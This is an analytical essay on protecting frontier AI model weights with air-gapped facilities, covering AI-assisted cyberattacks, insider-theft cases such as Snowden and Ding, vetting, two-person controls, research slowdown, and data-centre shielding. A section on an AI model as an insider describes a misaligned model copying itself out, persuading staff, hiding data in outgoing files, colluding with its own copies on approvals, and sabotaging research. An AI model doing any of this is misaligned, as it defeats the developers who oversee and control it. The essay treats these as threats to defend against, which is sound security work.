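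### How AI changes the balance

Until recently, attacks like these needed skilled people to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. AI models can now do much of both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, and assessed the two skills separately.

The evidence of progress is clearest for exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measured this skill, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend (plausibly three to 13). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the model could combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

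Its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations searching their own software, so they may have found more partly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried the model after earlier AI tools had already searched the code. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

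The period after a flaw becomes public grows more dangerous as attackers get better at exploiting flaws. Attackers can study a security fix to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn publicly known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. By September, an openly downloadable Chinese model had strong abilities of the same kind.

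Isolated networks already tend to get fixes late, so they would struggle to keep up. Old flaws can stay useful to attackers for a long time. Stuxnet, for example, spread between computers partly through a two-year-old flaw. An ESET researcher said that air-gapping doesn't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

But an attacker must reach an unpatched computer before it can exploit the flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could break into weakly defended systems, but its testers had given the model network access and had not yet tested it against hardened networks with active monitoring. An AI attacker with a connection can try something, read the error message and try again many times an hour. It loses most of that advantage if somebody has to carry a drive for each attempt. AI therefore probably strengthens the case for an air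 gap, because it helps remote attackers more than those who depend on couriers.

AI clusters may differ from other isolated networks because they contain powerful models. Malware that got inside might use one of these models to adapt to its surroundings without instructions from outside. This is speculative, but it is a reason to monitor requests from inside the network as closely as those from outside.

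Defenders can use the same models, and a leading AI company has its best model before anyone else does. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (trying to break into systems to find their weaknesses) in under three weeks. But finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

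In the short run, this favours attackers, especially against large connected systems with a lot of old software. A weight enclave is easier to defend because it runs only a few programs, and a company could have its best model search all of them for flaws before installing them. The enclave would still need regular fixes, though fewer if it runs less software, and each fix gives a compromised supplier another chance to get code inside.

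## Whether isolation reduces the risk from insiders

An air gap makes it harder for remote attackers to reach the weights, but it doesn't stop employees who are authorized to enter the facility. Critics of isolation therefore say it guards against the wrong people. It might also increase the danger, since a state that can no longer reach the weights from abroad will put more effort into recruiting someone who works in the facility.

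### How likely recruitment is to work

RAND's 2024 scores seem to support the critics. A score of 1 means an attack has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 2 | 2 | 4 |

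But the bottom row isn't directly comparable with the others. RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), plus any particular defence that the attack targets. The air-gap score is therefore for a company with an air gap, while the bribery score is for a company with hardly any protection against a bribed employee. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if the thief needed other attacks to finish the job. So the 5 for bribery doesn't mean that a state has an 80 per cent chance of buying a full copy from a well-run enclave.

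RAND's experts gave widely varying answers about human intelligence, the category that covers recruiting insiders. But they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that guarding against them deserves a lot of effort.

The claim that isolation pushes states towards recruitment is plausible, but the push would have to be strong to cancel the benefit. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the weights remotely and, independently, a 20 per cent chance of stealing them through a recruit. It then has a 44 per cent chance of succeeding at least one way. An air gap that cuts the remote chance to 5 per cent brings the total down to 24 per cent. If the state responds by recruiting harder and raises its chance there to 30 per cent, the total is about a third. The company is no better off only if the chance of successful recruitment doubles, to about 41 per cent. (These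 figures are invented.)

Isolation also forces a recruited insider to do more of the theft themselves. On a connected network, an employee might only have to plug in a device or hand over a password, and hackers abroad can do the rest. On an isolated network, someone has to find the files, copy them and carry them past the guards, which creates more chances of getting caught.

### What past insiders took

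Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, was about as isolated as a research laboratory can be. It stood on a remote mesa in New Mexico behind fences and guards, and censors read the staff's mail. At least two of its physicists still gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British scientist, handed papers to a courier in nearby Santa Fe. Theodore Hall, an American teenager, approached Soviet agents while on leave in New York in 1944.

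Los Alamos lacked strict compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular talks where scientific staff could discuss each other's problems. Tighter compartments would have limited what Fuchs and Hall learned from colleagues, but both men would still have known about implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium bomb, because they worked on it. The site's isolation did little to limit how much they took, since the most valuable information fitted on a few sheets of paper.

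Edward Snowden took far more in 2013, when he was a contractor with administrator privileges at an NSA site in Hawaii. He copied documents from classified networks that had no ordinary connection to the internet and, by his own account, carried them out on tiny memory cards. A congressional committee later put the total at 1.5 million documents, though Snowden has disputed official counts. If the committee was right and the documents averaged 100 kilobytes, they totaled 150 GB, slightly more than the reduced 125 GB copy of a model in the earlier example.

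The NSA's isolated network stopped Snowden from sending files out over the internet, but it hardly limited how much he could take once he could use a memory card. The agency had no effective check on one administrator copying files in bulk, and its rules on removable media failed. It introduced a two-person rule for administrators only after he leaked the files.

Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and worked inside a secure facility. From 2022 he copied out classified intelligence and shared it with an online chat group. When he began to worry that colleagues would notice, he took printed documents home and photographed them. Air Force investigators found that staff on night shifts were sometimes alone for hours and that nobody monitored what they printed. Supervisors had also noticed his interest in intelligence he didn't need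 for his job, but failed to report it fully.

The missing controls in Teixeira's case were supervision and a limit on printing. Isolation probably did reduce how much he leaked, because he had to rely on notes and paper, and he leaked hundreds of documents rather than hundreds of thousands. Stealing weights on paper would be impractical, since a 2 TB file would fill more than 600 million pages at 3,000 characters a page.

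Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, could take information out more easily because he had internet access. The US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment lists guards, cameras and badge readers among Google's precautions, but none of these blocked that access. Prosecutors said Ding copied information into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, this got past the software Google used to detect leaks.

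The uploads continued for almost a year, from May 2022 to May 2023. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They would help someone build a facility for training models, but the reported material did not include model weights.

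A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

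After the August ruling, Ding's case is evidence about a dishonest employee with business ambitions, not an insider recruited by a state. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still uploaded more than 1,000 files, so a trained thief could presumably do better.

An isolated network would have blocked Ding's uploads and forced him to use paper, a camera or a drive. But Google could also have stopped this theft without isolating its network, by blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts or requiring a second person to approve transfers of sensitive files.

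### Making theft need more than one person

To steal weights, an insider must read the whole file, copy it to a storage device and get the device out of the building. A company can make each step harder.

A developer can start by making sure that no single account, even an administrator's, can export the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests enforcing this with cryptography, by splitting a secret between two people so that neither part works without the other. A single corrupt administrator then can't bypass the rule by changing a setting, as long as no other account can reach the unencrypted weights.

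The rule works best when few people can take part. If 50 custodians each have an independent 2 per cent chance of being corrupt, as in Nevo's illustration, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one bad custodian but only a 26 per cent chance of two or more. With ten custodians, the chance of two or more falls below 2 per cent. The bad custodians would also have to work together, and the draft standard mentions rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. However, a state that has recruited one custodian may well look for a second, so the two risks aren't really independent. The rule also provides no protection if a colleague approves every request without reading it.

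The draft's building rules could add to the risk from insiders. Anyone without the highest staff rating needs an escort who has it, so a company with hundreds of researchers in its secure offices would need many top-rated staff just to escort them. Unless the company separated escort duty from access to the weights, it would increase the number of people an attacker would want to recruit.

Device bans are meant to stop insiders from copying the weights. RAND would prohibit devices near the weights at SL4 and supervise everyone's access at SL5. A fingernail-sized memory card is hard to find in a search, so it helps if the machines also have no port that accepts one. RAND's 50 GB monthly limit for an isolated network also applies to people with approved access.

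These controls also work without an air gap. A company could require two approvals and disable USB ports on a connected network, and it would make sense to do so before isolating the network. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading companies were only just finishing SL2. Controls on insiders also help against outsiders, because a hacker who steals an employee's password faces the same limits as the employee.

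Isolation reduces the number of ways data can leave, so there are fewer to monitor. If data can leave only on approved discs, a guard can count the discs. On a connected network, two corrupt employees might find a forgotten route to the internet, or someone might hide part of the weights in an ordinary-looking upload. An isolated facility loses most of this advantage if it doesn't limit discs and drives, as the NSA found with Snowden.

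### Five levels of trust

The draft standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, called SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access they give to protected models and critical equipment. The checks and obligations increase with the level:

| Level | Additional obligations at this level | Checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring | Background disclosure; periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months |
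| SenL-2 | Same as SenL-1 | Criminal checks and account audits continue |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | More monitoring than at SenL-2 |
| SenL-4 | Reporting travel; accepting two-person approval | Interviews with the employee and references |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Special custodian rules; restrictions after leaving the company | Interviews; intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months |

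Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form applicants for US security clearances complete. The company checks the answers against records that private employers can lawfully get. It screens people again when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern.

The difference between screening every 18 months and every 13 is small. On either schedule, a custodian who takes a bribe the week after an interview might not face another for more than a year, so day-to-day monitoring matters more than the interview. Colleagues can do some of that monitoring. Teixeira's supervisors had noticed warning signs, and a company can encourage staff to report such signs and make sure somebody acts on the reports.

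The draft also allows people to start work before their vetting is complete if the company adds other safeguards. This is understandable when companies are competing for researchers, but custodians should complete vetting first. Letting new staff work on small, unprotected models while they wait would be safer.

### What a government can find out

Private vetting can catch an applicant who lies about a degree or hides a criminal conviction, but it is much less likely to catch an agent whose foreign employer has prepared a false history, or an honest employee whom somebody blackmails three years later. RAND gives top-priority state operations a 5 for planting job candidates, and such an operation could spend years preparing a candidate.

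A government has several advantages over a company in vetting staff. Its investigators can search intelligence and law enforcement records that a company can't see, and its counterintelligence officers may know that a foreign intelligence service is approaching AI researchers. Some agencies use lie-detector tests, which US law bars most private employers from giving, though the tests' reliability is doubtful. Lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, is a federal crime, whereas somebody who lies on a company's version of the form mainly risks losing the job.

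The draft describes its vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but acknowledges that private vetting is "inherently limited". It leaves open whether the scheme is good enough for SL5. To get clearances for its employees, a company might need classified government contracts, an arrangement to share information or a new law. Employees can't apply for clearances themselves, because a government agency has to sponsor the work. A Top Secret investigation can also take many months.

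A clearance is still far from a guarantee. Fuchs, Hall, Snowden and Teixeira had all passed official checks of some kind, though wartime checks were much cruder than today's. Around four million Americans have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years, and very few have become known spies or leakers. That is reassuring, but the count leaves out anyone who hasn't been caught, and a state trying to steal the weights would concentrate on the few dozen people who could reach them.

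### Researchers born abroad

Strict clearance rules would exclude many of the people who build leading models. Non-citizens can't normally get US clearances, and naturalised citizens with close relatives abroad can face longer investigations or refusal. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a major AI conference in 2022. It found that 38 per cent of top researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures are four years old, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Many of the researchers may since have become US citizens.

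Foreign ties are worth examining because a government can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, however loyal the employee is. Employers can respond by asking about pressure, offering help, and making sure that no single person can hand over the weights even under threat. The risk of such threats is a poor argument for treating birthplace as evidence of disloyalty. Ding is a Chinese national and Fuchs was born in Germany, but Hall, Snowden and Teixeira were born in the United States.

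A private company that rejects applicants because of their national origin may also break US discrimination law. Its legal position is stronger when a government contract requires a clearance. This gives companies another reason to want government involvement, but that involvement would also let them exclude people who could safely work outside the weight enclave.

Excluding researchers as security risks can directly help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his US clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he later led its missile programme. An AI company that pushes out its foreign-born researchers would also lose people who know its methods, and some would probably join competitors.

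Limiting the strictest vetting to people who handle the weights would avoid most of this damage. A company might need to clear only 10 or 20 people, while hundreds of others continued their research through an interface that doesn't let them copy a model. Extending the same vetting to everyone who knows a valuable method would affect far more people.

### Secrets that leave in memory

An employee can't memorise terabytes of weights, so a company can protect the weights by controlling machines, discs and doors. Those controls don't stop an employee from remembering a training method and sharing it. RAND pointed out in 2024 that even a model's architecture could leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many engineers need to know the architecture to do their jobs.

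Two-person rules help much less here, because a second person who can refuse to sign an export can't stop a colleague from repeating an idea over dinner. Fuchs needed only a few pages, and an AI researcher may need less. Compartmentalization, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, helps more because it reduces the number of people who know a whole secret.

Employees who aren't spies can also leak secrets, for example by revealing one accidentally in a conference talk or by taking a job with a competitor. An isolated building doesn't prevent either, though soundproof rooms and a rule against discussing work outside might reduce careless talk.

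A company that isolates its research network can therefore still expect to lose some of its methods through insiders. It has a much better chance of keeping the weights, provided it controls what staff take out of the facility and doesn't let anyone act alone.

### An AI model as the insider

The draft standard also treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as an insider. Such a model might try to copy itself to a computer outside the company or sabotage the research it is asked to do. An attacker might also tamper with a model to make it behave this way.

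Isolation could hinder a model trying to escape more than it hinders a human thief. A model can't carry a drive out of the building, so without a network route it would have to trick or persuade somebody to help, or hide data in files that staff would take out anyway. Two-person approval would help only if people or genuinely different systems give the approvals, because two copies of the same model might share aims and approve each other's requests.

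Isolation does little against sabotage by the model, because the model is already inside the facility and the company wants to use its work. A model can introduce a subtle error into an experiment without an internet connection, and the company has to check the work to find it.

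## What isolation costs in research speed

People work more slowly in an isolated facility, whether or not anyone ever attacks it. Estimates of how much more slowly are largely guesswork, but the causes of the delay are easier to identify.

### Where the time goes

A researcher on an ordinary network who hits an error can look it up, install a free software package and try again within minutes. On an isolated network, somebody has to inspect the package first. An AI project may rely on hundreds of packages, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that a company review each one, lock its version and open unfamiliar code only on a separate machine. They have good reason, since in one case they cite, attackers replaced a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, with a malicious version that took data from infected systems.

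A company can keep approved copies of popular packages inside the network, so most requests need not take longer than before. Researchers would wait mainly for new tools and data. RAND's fourth level for secrets also bans AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, but an AI developer can run its own model inside the network.

How much code review slows research depends on how long the experiments take. If a training run lasts five days and review adds one, a team that does nothing else while it waits completes 17 per cent fewer runs. If the run lasts two hours, a one-day review takes up most of the schedule. The ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves slows debugging most, because a researcher who changes a line forty times a day can't have each version tested and signed. Testing code on a smaller model outside the enclave will catch many mistakes, but some failures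 appear only at full scale.

A researcher who spends an extra half-hour a day on travel, phone lockers and exit searches loses about 6 per cent of an eight-hour day. RAND's fourth security level allows remote work only from approved fixed locations. The fifth allows no remote work on the secrets it protects, and its list of measures includes living quarters on site. A researcher who would have restarted a failed run from home at midnight must drive in or leave expensive chips idle until morning.

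The effects of restricting discussion are harder to measure. At RAND's fifth level, people in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other, and moving between compartments requires a formal review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "particularly challenging" for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. Separate teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments. Travel limits and publication reviews make the job less attractive, and losing one outstanding researcher to a competitor could set a company back more than months of small delays would.

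Most of these burdens come from protecting methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting algorithmic secrets to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because those secrets are in people's conversations and documents. A company that isolates only its weights can spare most researchers the compartments and much of the code review, though under the SL5 Task Force's draft those researchers would still work in shielded offices.

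### Evidence from other secret work

No published trial compares similar AI teams working with and without isolation. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted discussed the costs, but neither that study nor the SL5 draft gives a figure for the slowdown.

The nearest measurements come from ordinary software companies. The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, by Google's DORA research group, surveyed about 1,000 people who build and run software. Those whose changes needed formal approval from outside the team were 2.6 times more likely to be in the slowest and least reliable group. The survey found no sign that outside approval reduced failures. But its data were self-reported, and poor performance may lead organisations to add approvals. It also covered accidental failures, so it is weak evidence on whether review stops spies.

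Classified software work doesn't have to be slow. In 2017, a small US Air Force team, later known as Kessel Run, took about four months to build a tool for planning mid-air refuelling, which staff in Qatar had been doing on a whiteboard. The developers wrote the code on ordinary connected computers and then moved it to a classified network. This is encouraging for designs that let researchers develop methods outside the enclave, but refuelling software, unlike AI research, doesn't require constant experiments on the secret being protected.

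A facility that tracks every disk can lose a lot of research time to a bookkeeping mistake. In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped nearly all work there after two classified disks seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student. Some operations took months to restart, and official estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and the inventory was wrong. Because the shutdown also followed the injury, the whole cost can't be attributed to security.

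The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered secret during the Second World War, and found that secrecy reduced later inventions building on them. AI companies already keep many of their methods from one another, so isolation would reduce follow-on inventions less than the wartime orders did.

AI companies have published almost nothing about how much isolation slows their research. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could discuss its o1 model during development, so staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before talking about it in a shared office. OpenAI finished the model and stayed among the leading AI companies, so the rule was evidently manageable, but outsiders can't tell how much sooner the company would have finished without it.

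### Aschenbrenner's reply

Aschenbrenner argues that worries about speed confuse a company's interest with its country's. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown may lose to a competitor that doesn't. If every American company accepts it, none falls behind the others, and the country keeps its secrets while doing research at 90 per cent of its former speed. He thinks that is clearly better than moving at full speed while a rival steals everything.

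A company with a three-month lead that works 10 per cent more slowly than its competitor loses 1.2 months of that lead each year, so the lead is gone in two and a half years. At the same rate, a country with a 12-month lead would take ten years to lose it, provided its rival's speed stayed the same. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, not estimated from data, but the same reasoning applies to other figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

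By the same argument, one careful company can't do much for the country by itself. To take invented figures, suppose three American companies have equally good models, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of losing its weights to China. The chance that at least one does is 78 per cent. If one company isolates its weights and cuts its own chance to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 68 per cent, because China can still steal from the other two. If all three do it, the overall chance falls to 27 per cent. A company that isolates its weights therefore bears the whole burden of doing so, while much of the benefit depends on what its competitors do.

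A common rule would solve this, and some company leaders now want one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing of leading models. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to check how well companies protect their weights. The tests would not require any particular building, so a company could pass with whatever measures slowed it least.

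Aschenbrenner also expects the US government to demand extreme security eventually, and argues that a company that had tightened its rules step by step would suffer less than one that had to change everything at once. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret and stay competitive even though an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. But those firms need network connections to trade, so their example supports strict personnel rules better than it supports air gaps.

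### Lead kept against speed lost

Comparing 90 per cent of normal speed with losing everything assumes that theft is certain without isolation and impossible with it. A fairer comparison allows for theft either way. Suppose a country starts the year with a lead of *L* months, and a theft during the year would wipe it out. The chance of theft is *p* without isolation and *q* with it, and isolation slows research by a fraction *s*. The lead it can expect at the end of the year is:

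- without isolation, (1 − *p*) × *L*
- with isolation, (1 − *q*) × (*L* − 12*s*)

Isolation preserves more of the lead if *s* is less than (*L*/12) × (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). The table applies this to some invented cases.

| Lead at the start | Chance of theft without isolation | Chance of theft with isolation | Expected lead without isolation | Expected lead with isolation and a 10% slowdown | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
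|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 10% | 6.0 months | 9.7 months | 44% |
| 12 months | 50% | 45% | 6.0 months | 5.9 months | 9% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 10.8 months | 10.3 months | 5% |
| 3 months | 50% | 10% | 1.5 months | 1.6 months | 11% |
| 3 months | 10% | 5% | 2.7 months | 1.7 months | 1% |

Aschenbrenner's conclusion that isolation is worthwhile holds in the first row even if isolation slows research four times as much as he supposes. That row is close to the estimate he cites from an unnamed security expert. With a three-month lead and the same chances of theft, isolation is barely worthwhile if it slows research by 10 per cent, and no longer worthwhile at 12 per cent.

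The second row matters most for the choice between designs. A company that already has a tight output cap, blocked USB ports and a two-person rule may have removed much of the danger. The right value for *p* is therefore the chance of theft with those measures in place, not the chance at today's companies. If the measures have cut that chance to 20 per cent and full isolation would halve it, a country with a 12-month lead should accept a slowdown of no more than 11 per cent in exchange for full isolation.

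The comparison leaves out the possibility that a thief without enough chips might not catch up completely, which would weaken the case for isolation. It also leaves out the serious harm that stolen weights could help a terrorist group or a careless government do without affecting anyone's lead, and that harm makes the case stronger. Finally, the formula treats a month of lead as equally valuable at all times, though a month might matter far more just before AI can automate its own research.

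### When agents do the research

OpenAI already gives much of its research work to AI agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the agents produced more than three days of research output for each day the company's human researchers worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what to do, while the agents mostly write code, run evaluations, fix problems and monitor experiments.

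Much of the work AI agents do suits an isolated network. Commutes, phone bans and windowless rooms don't affect agents. They can use a stored copy of the scientific literature instead of browsing the web, and they can run overnight. If agents do three-quarters of the work, rules that lengthen people's workdays affect a smaller share of it.

But the agents still need people. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an AI "research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction. eWeek reports that high-level planning remained a small part of the agents' work. According to The Rundown AI, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

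A researcher can fix a stuck agent from home if the network is connected, but an isolated network requires somebody to be in the building. If staff are there 50 hours a week and agents get stuck at random times, about 70 per cent of the problems will arise when nobody is around. Night shifts would fix this at some expense, and the need for them should shrink if agents get better at finishing long tasks alone.

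Reviewing the agents' code could be a bigger problem. The SL5 draft lets agents run unreviewed experiments on confined machines outside the weight enclave, so the review workload depends on how many experiments move inside. Suppose agents run 1,000 experiments a day and each review takes two hours. The company would need five full-time reviewers if 2 per cent of the experiments move into the enclave, and 50 if 20 per cent do. Other AI models could do some of the checking, but a company worried about misaligned or compromised models can't rely on them alone. Agents that try more ideas will also request more outside software and data, all of which must pass through the staging area.

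As research gets faster, a fixed delay takes up more of the total time. If preparing an experiment takes four days and reviewing it takes one, review is a fifth of the cycle. If agents cut preparation to one day, the same review is half of it. Isolation could therefore slow a company that automates its research without speeding up its reviews by far more than Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent, just as its weights become most worth stealing.

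None of OpenAI's figures come from an isolated network or measure the agents' effect on overall progress. The Rundown AI reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to agents.

### A delay of six weeks and a delay every day

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did this mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

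Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff off the teams that make its models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Deutscher reports that the company is replacing other companies' software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. That work is slow, and it addresses the same supplier risk that makes importing software into an isolated network so laborious. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic is building an air-gapped site, and some of the six-week delay is for alignment, so the delay can't be used to estimate how much isolation slows research.

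Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't rule out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down for security.

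Anthropic's competitors may not gain the full six weeks. Deutscher reports that OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model. In September, Nolan had reported that both companies stopped some training after incidents with AI agents, Anthropic for several weeks and OpenAI for two weeks. When rivals slow down together, each loses less of its competitive position, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies, though these companies slowed down without a common rule.

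A single delay may change the pace of AI very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that putting off pretraining for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's model suggests that keeping this up as AI progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. The model is speculative and its results are very uncertain, but they illustrate how a short, repeated wait can matter more than a longer one that happens once.

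Isolation mostly causes recurring delays. A permanent 10 per cent slowdown loses about 36 days of work in its first year. After 14 months, the total loss exceeds that from a single six-week delay, and it keeps growing. Isolation would also cause a one-off disruption while staff moved offices, rebuilt their tools and learned the rules. A company can schedule that disruption for a convenient time, as Anthropic scheduled its delay. It can limit the permanent slowdown only by keeping most researchers outside the strictest rules, speeding up reviews, or waiting to isolate until it has a model that needs it.

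## Whether isolation fits large computing clusters and paying customers

Even if a developer accepts slower research, isolation might not suit its data centres or its business. SCIF rules suit rooms where people read documents and talk, but AI data centres can be far larger. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes Fairwater, a series of linked sites for training and running leading models, with multi-gigawatt campuses and hundreds of thousands of AI chips in each region. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says each rack holds up to 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts. At that density, a gigawatt would power about 7,000 racks, or half a million chips, if none of it were used for cooling.

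### Walls, pipes and repair crews

A building with a hundred times the floor area of a room needs only about ten times the length of wall, so walls are the easy part to scale up. But the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also requires radio shielding, which has to cover the floor and ceiling too, and their area grows a hundredfold.

The openings in the shell are a harder problem. Under the draft, every opening for air, power or fire suppression must keep the barrier intact. Fairwater's cooling system pipes hot liquid out of the building to what Microsoft calls one of the largest chiller plants on the planet, then pipes it back. A metal pipe joined to the shielding blocks radio waves only below a certain frequency. Widening the pipe or filling it with liquid lowers that frequency, so more radio waves can leak through. Engineers could use many narrow pipes, or put a heat exchanger at the wall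 to carry heat across the barrier while the inner liquid stays inside. Chiller maintenance crews would then never need to enter the secure area.

The draft also calls for a shielded enclosure around each rack in a weight enclave. An enclave with 200,000 chips would have about 2,800 racks, and each enclosure would need openings for coolant, power and data. The task force hasn't decided whether racks need the full shielding specification or a weaker one. It also hasn't decided whether to separate an enclave by rack, by room or by building, or how to keep shared power and cooling from linking one secure area to another. These choices could considerably change the price of a large site.

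Power raises a similar problem. The draft requires dedicated equipment to stop eavesdroppers from learning secrets through the power line, whereas Microsoft left out back-up generators and battery supplies for the chips at its Atlanta site to save money and time. But very large jobs make a site's power use swing enough to cause problems for the grid, so Microsoft smooths the swings with on-site energy storage and filler work for idle chips. This should also hide some of what an eavesdropper could learn. A line feeding thousands of racks also mixes their signals, so eavesdropping beside a single rack is probably a greater concern.

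*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft guidance SP 800-239, reports that hardware at the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Repair crews do enter Red Zones, where the SL5 draft requires a contractor to have a constant escort with the highest staff rating and two authorised people to be present. If a site needed 40 one-hour repairs a day, they would take 80 hours of top-rated staff time, or ten people working eight-hour shifts.

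Ten salaries are small compared with the cost of the chips, and the company can reduce the number of visits. Guo and Tomlinson describe software that recovers from a failed chip without stopping the training run, so a broken machine can often wait for a scheduled repair day. Construction and major upgrades bring in far more contractors, but the company can finish and inspect a building before moving any weights into it. When it replaces the chips a few years later, it could remove the weights from one building at a time.

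None of this makes a SCIF-grade AI site impossible, and companies have begun to plan some. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading developers, will run its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres. Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle the accreditation and secure design. The plan, announced in July 2026, is evidence of demand and of what the companies think they can build, but not of a working site at Fairwater's scale.

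There seems to be no public estimate of what a gigawatt site under SCIF rules would cost or how long it would take to build. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a $9 billion request for US intelligence agencies, partly for data centres with enough power and liquid cooling for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. As of May, Congress had not yet approved it. The request covers chips as well as buildings, so we can't tell from it how much the security adds to the cost. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but much of that would go on chips and power that a developer would buy anyway.

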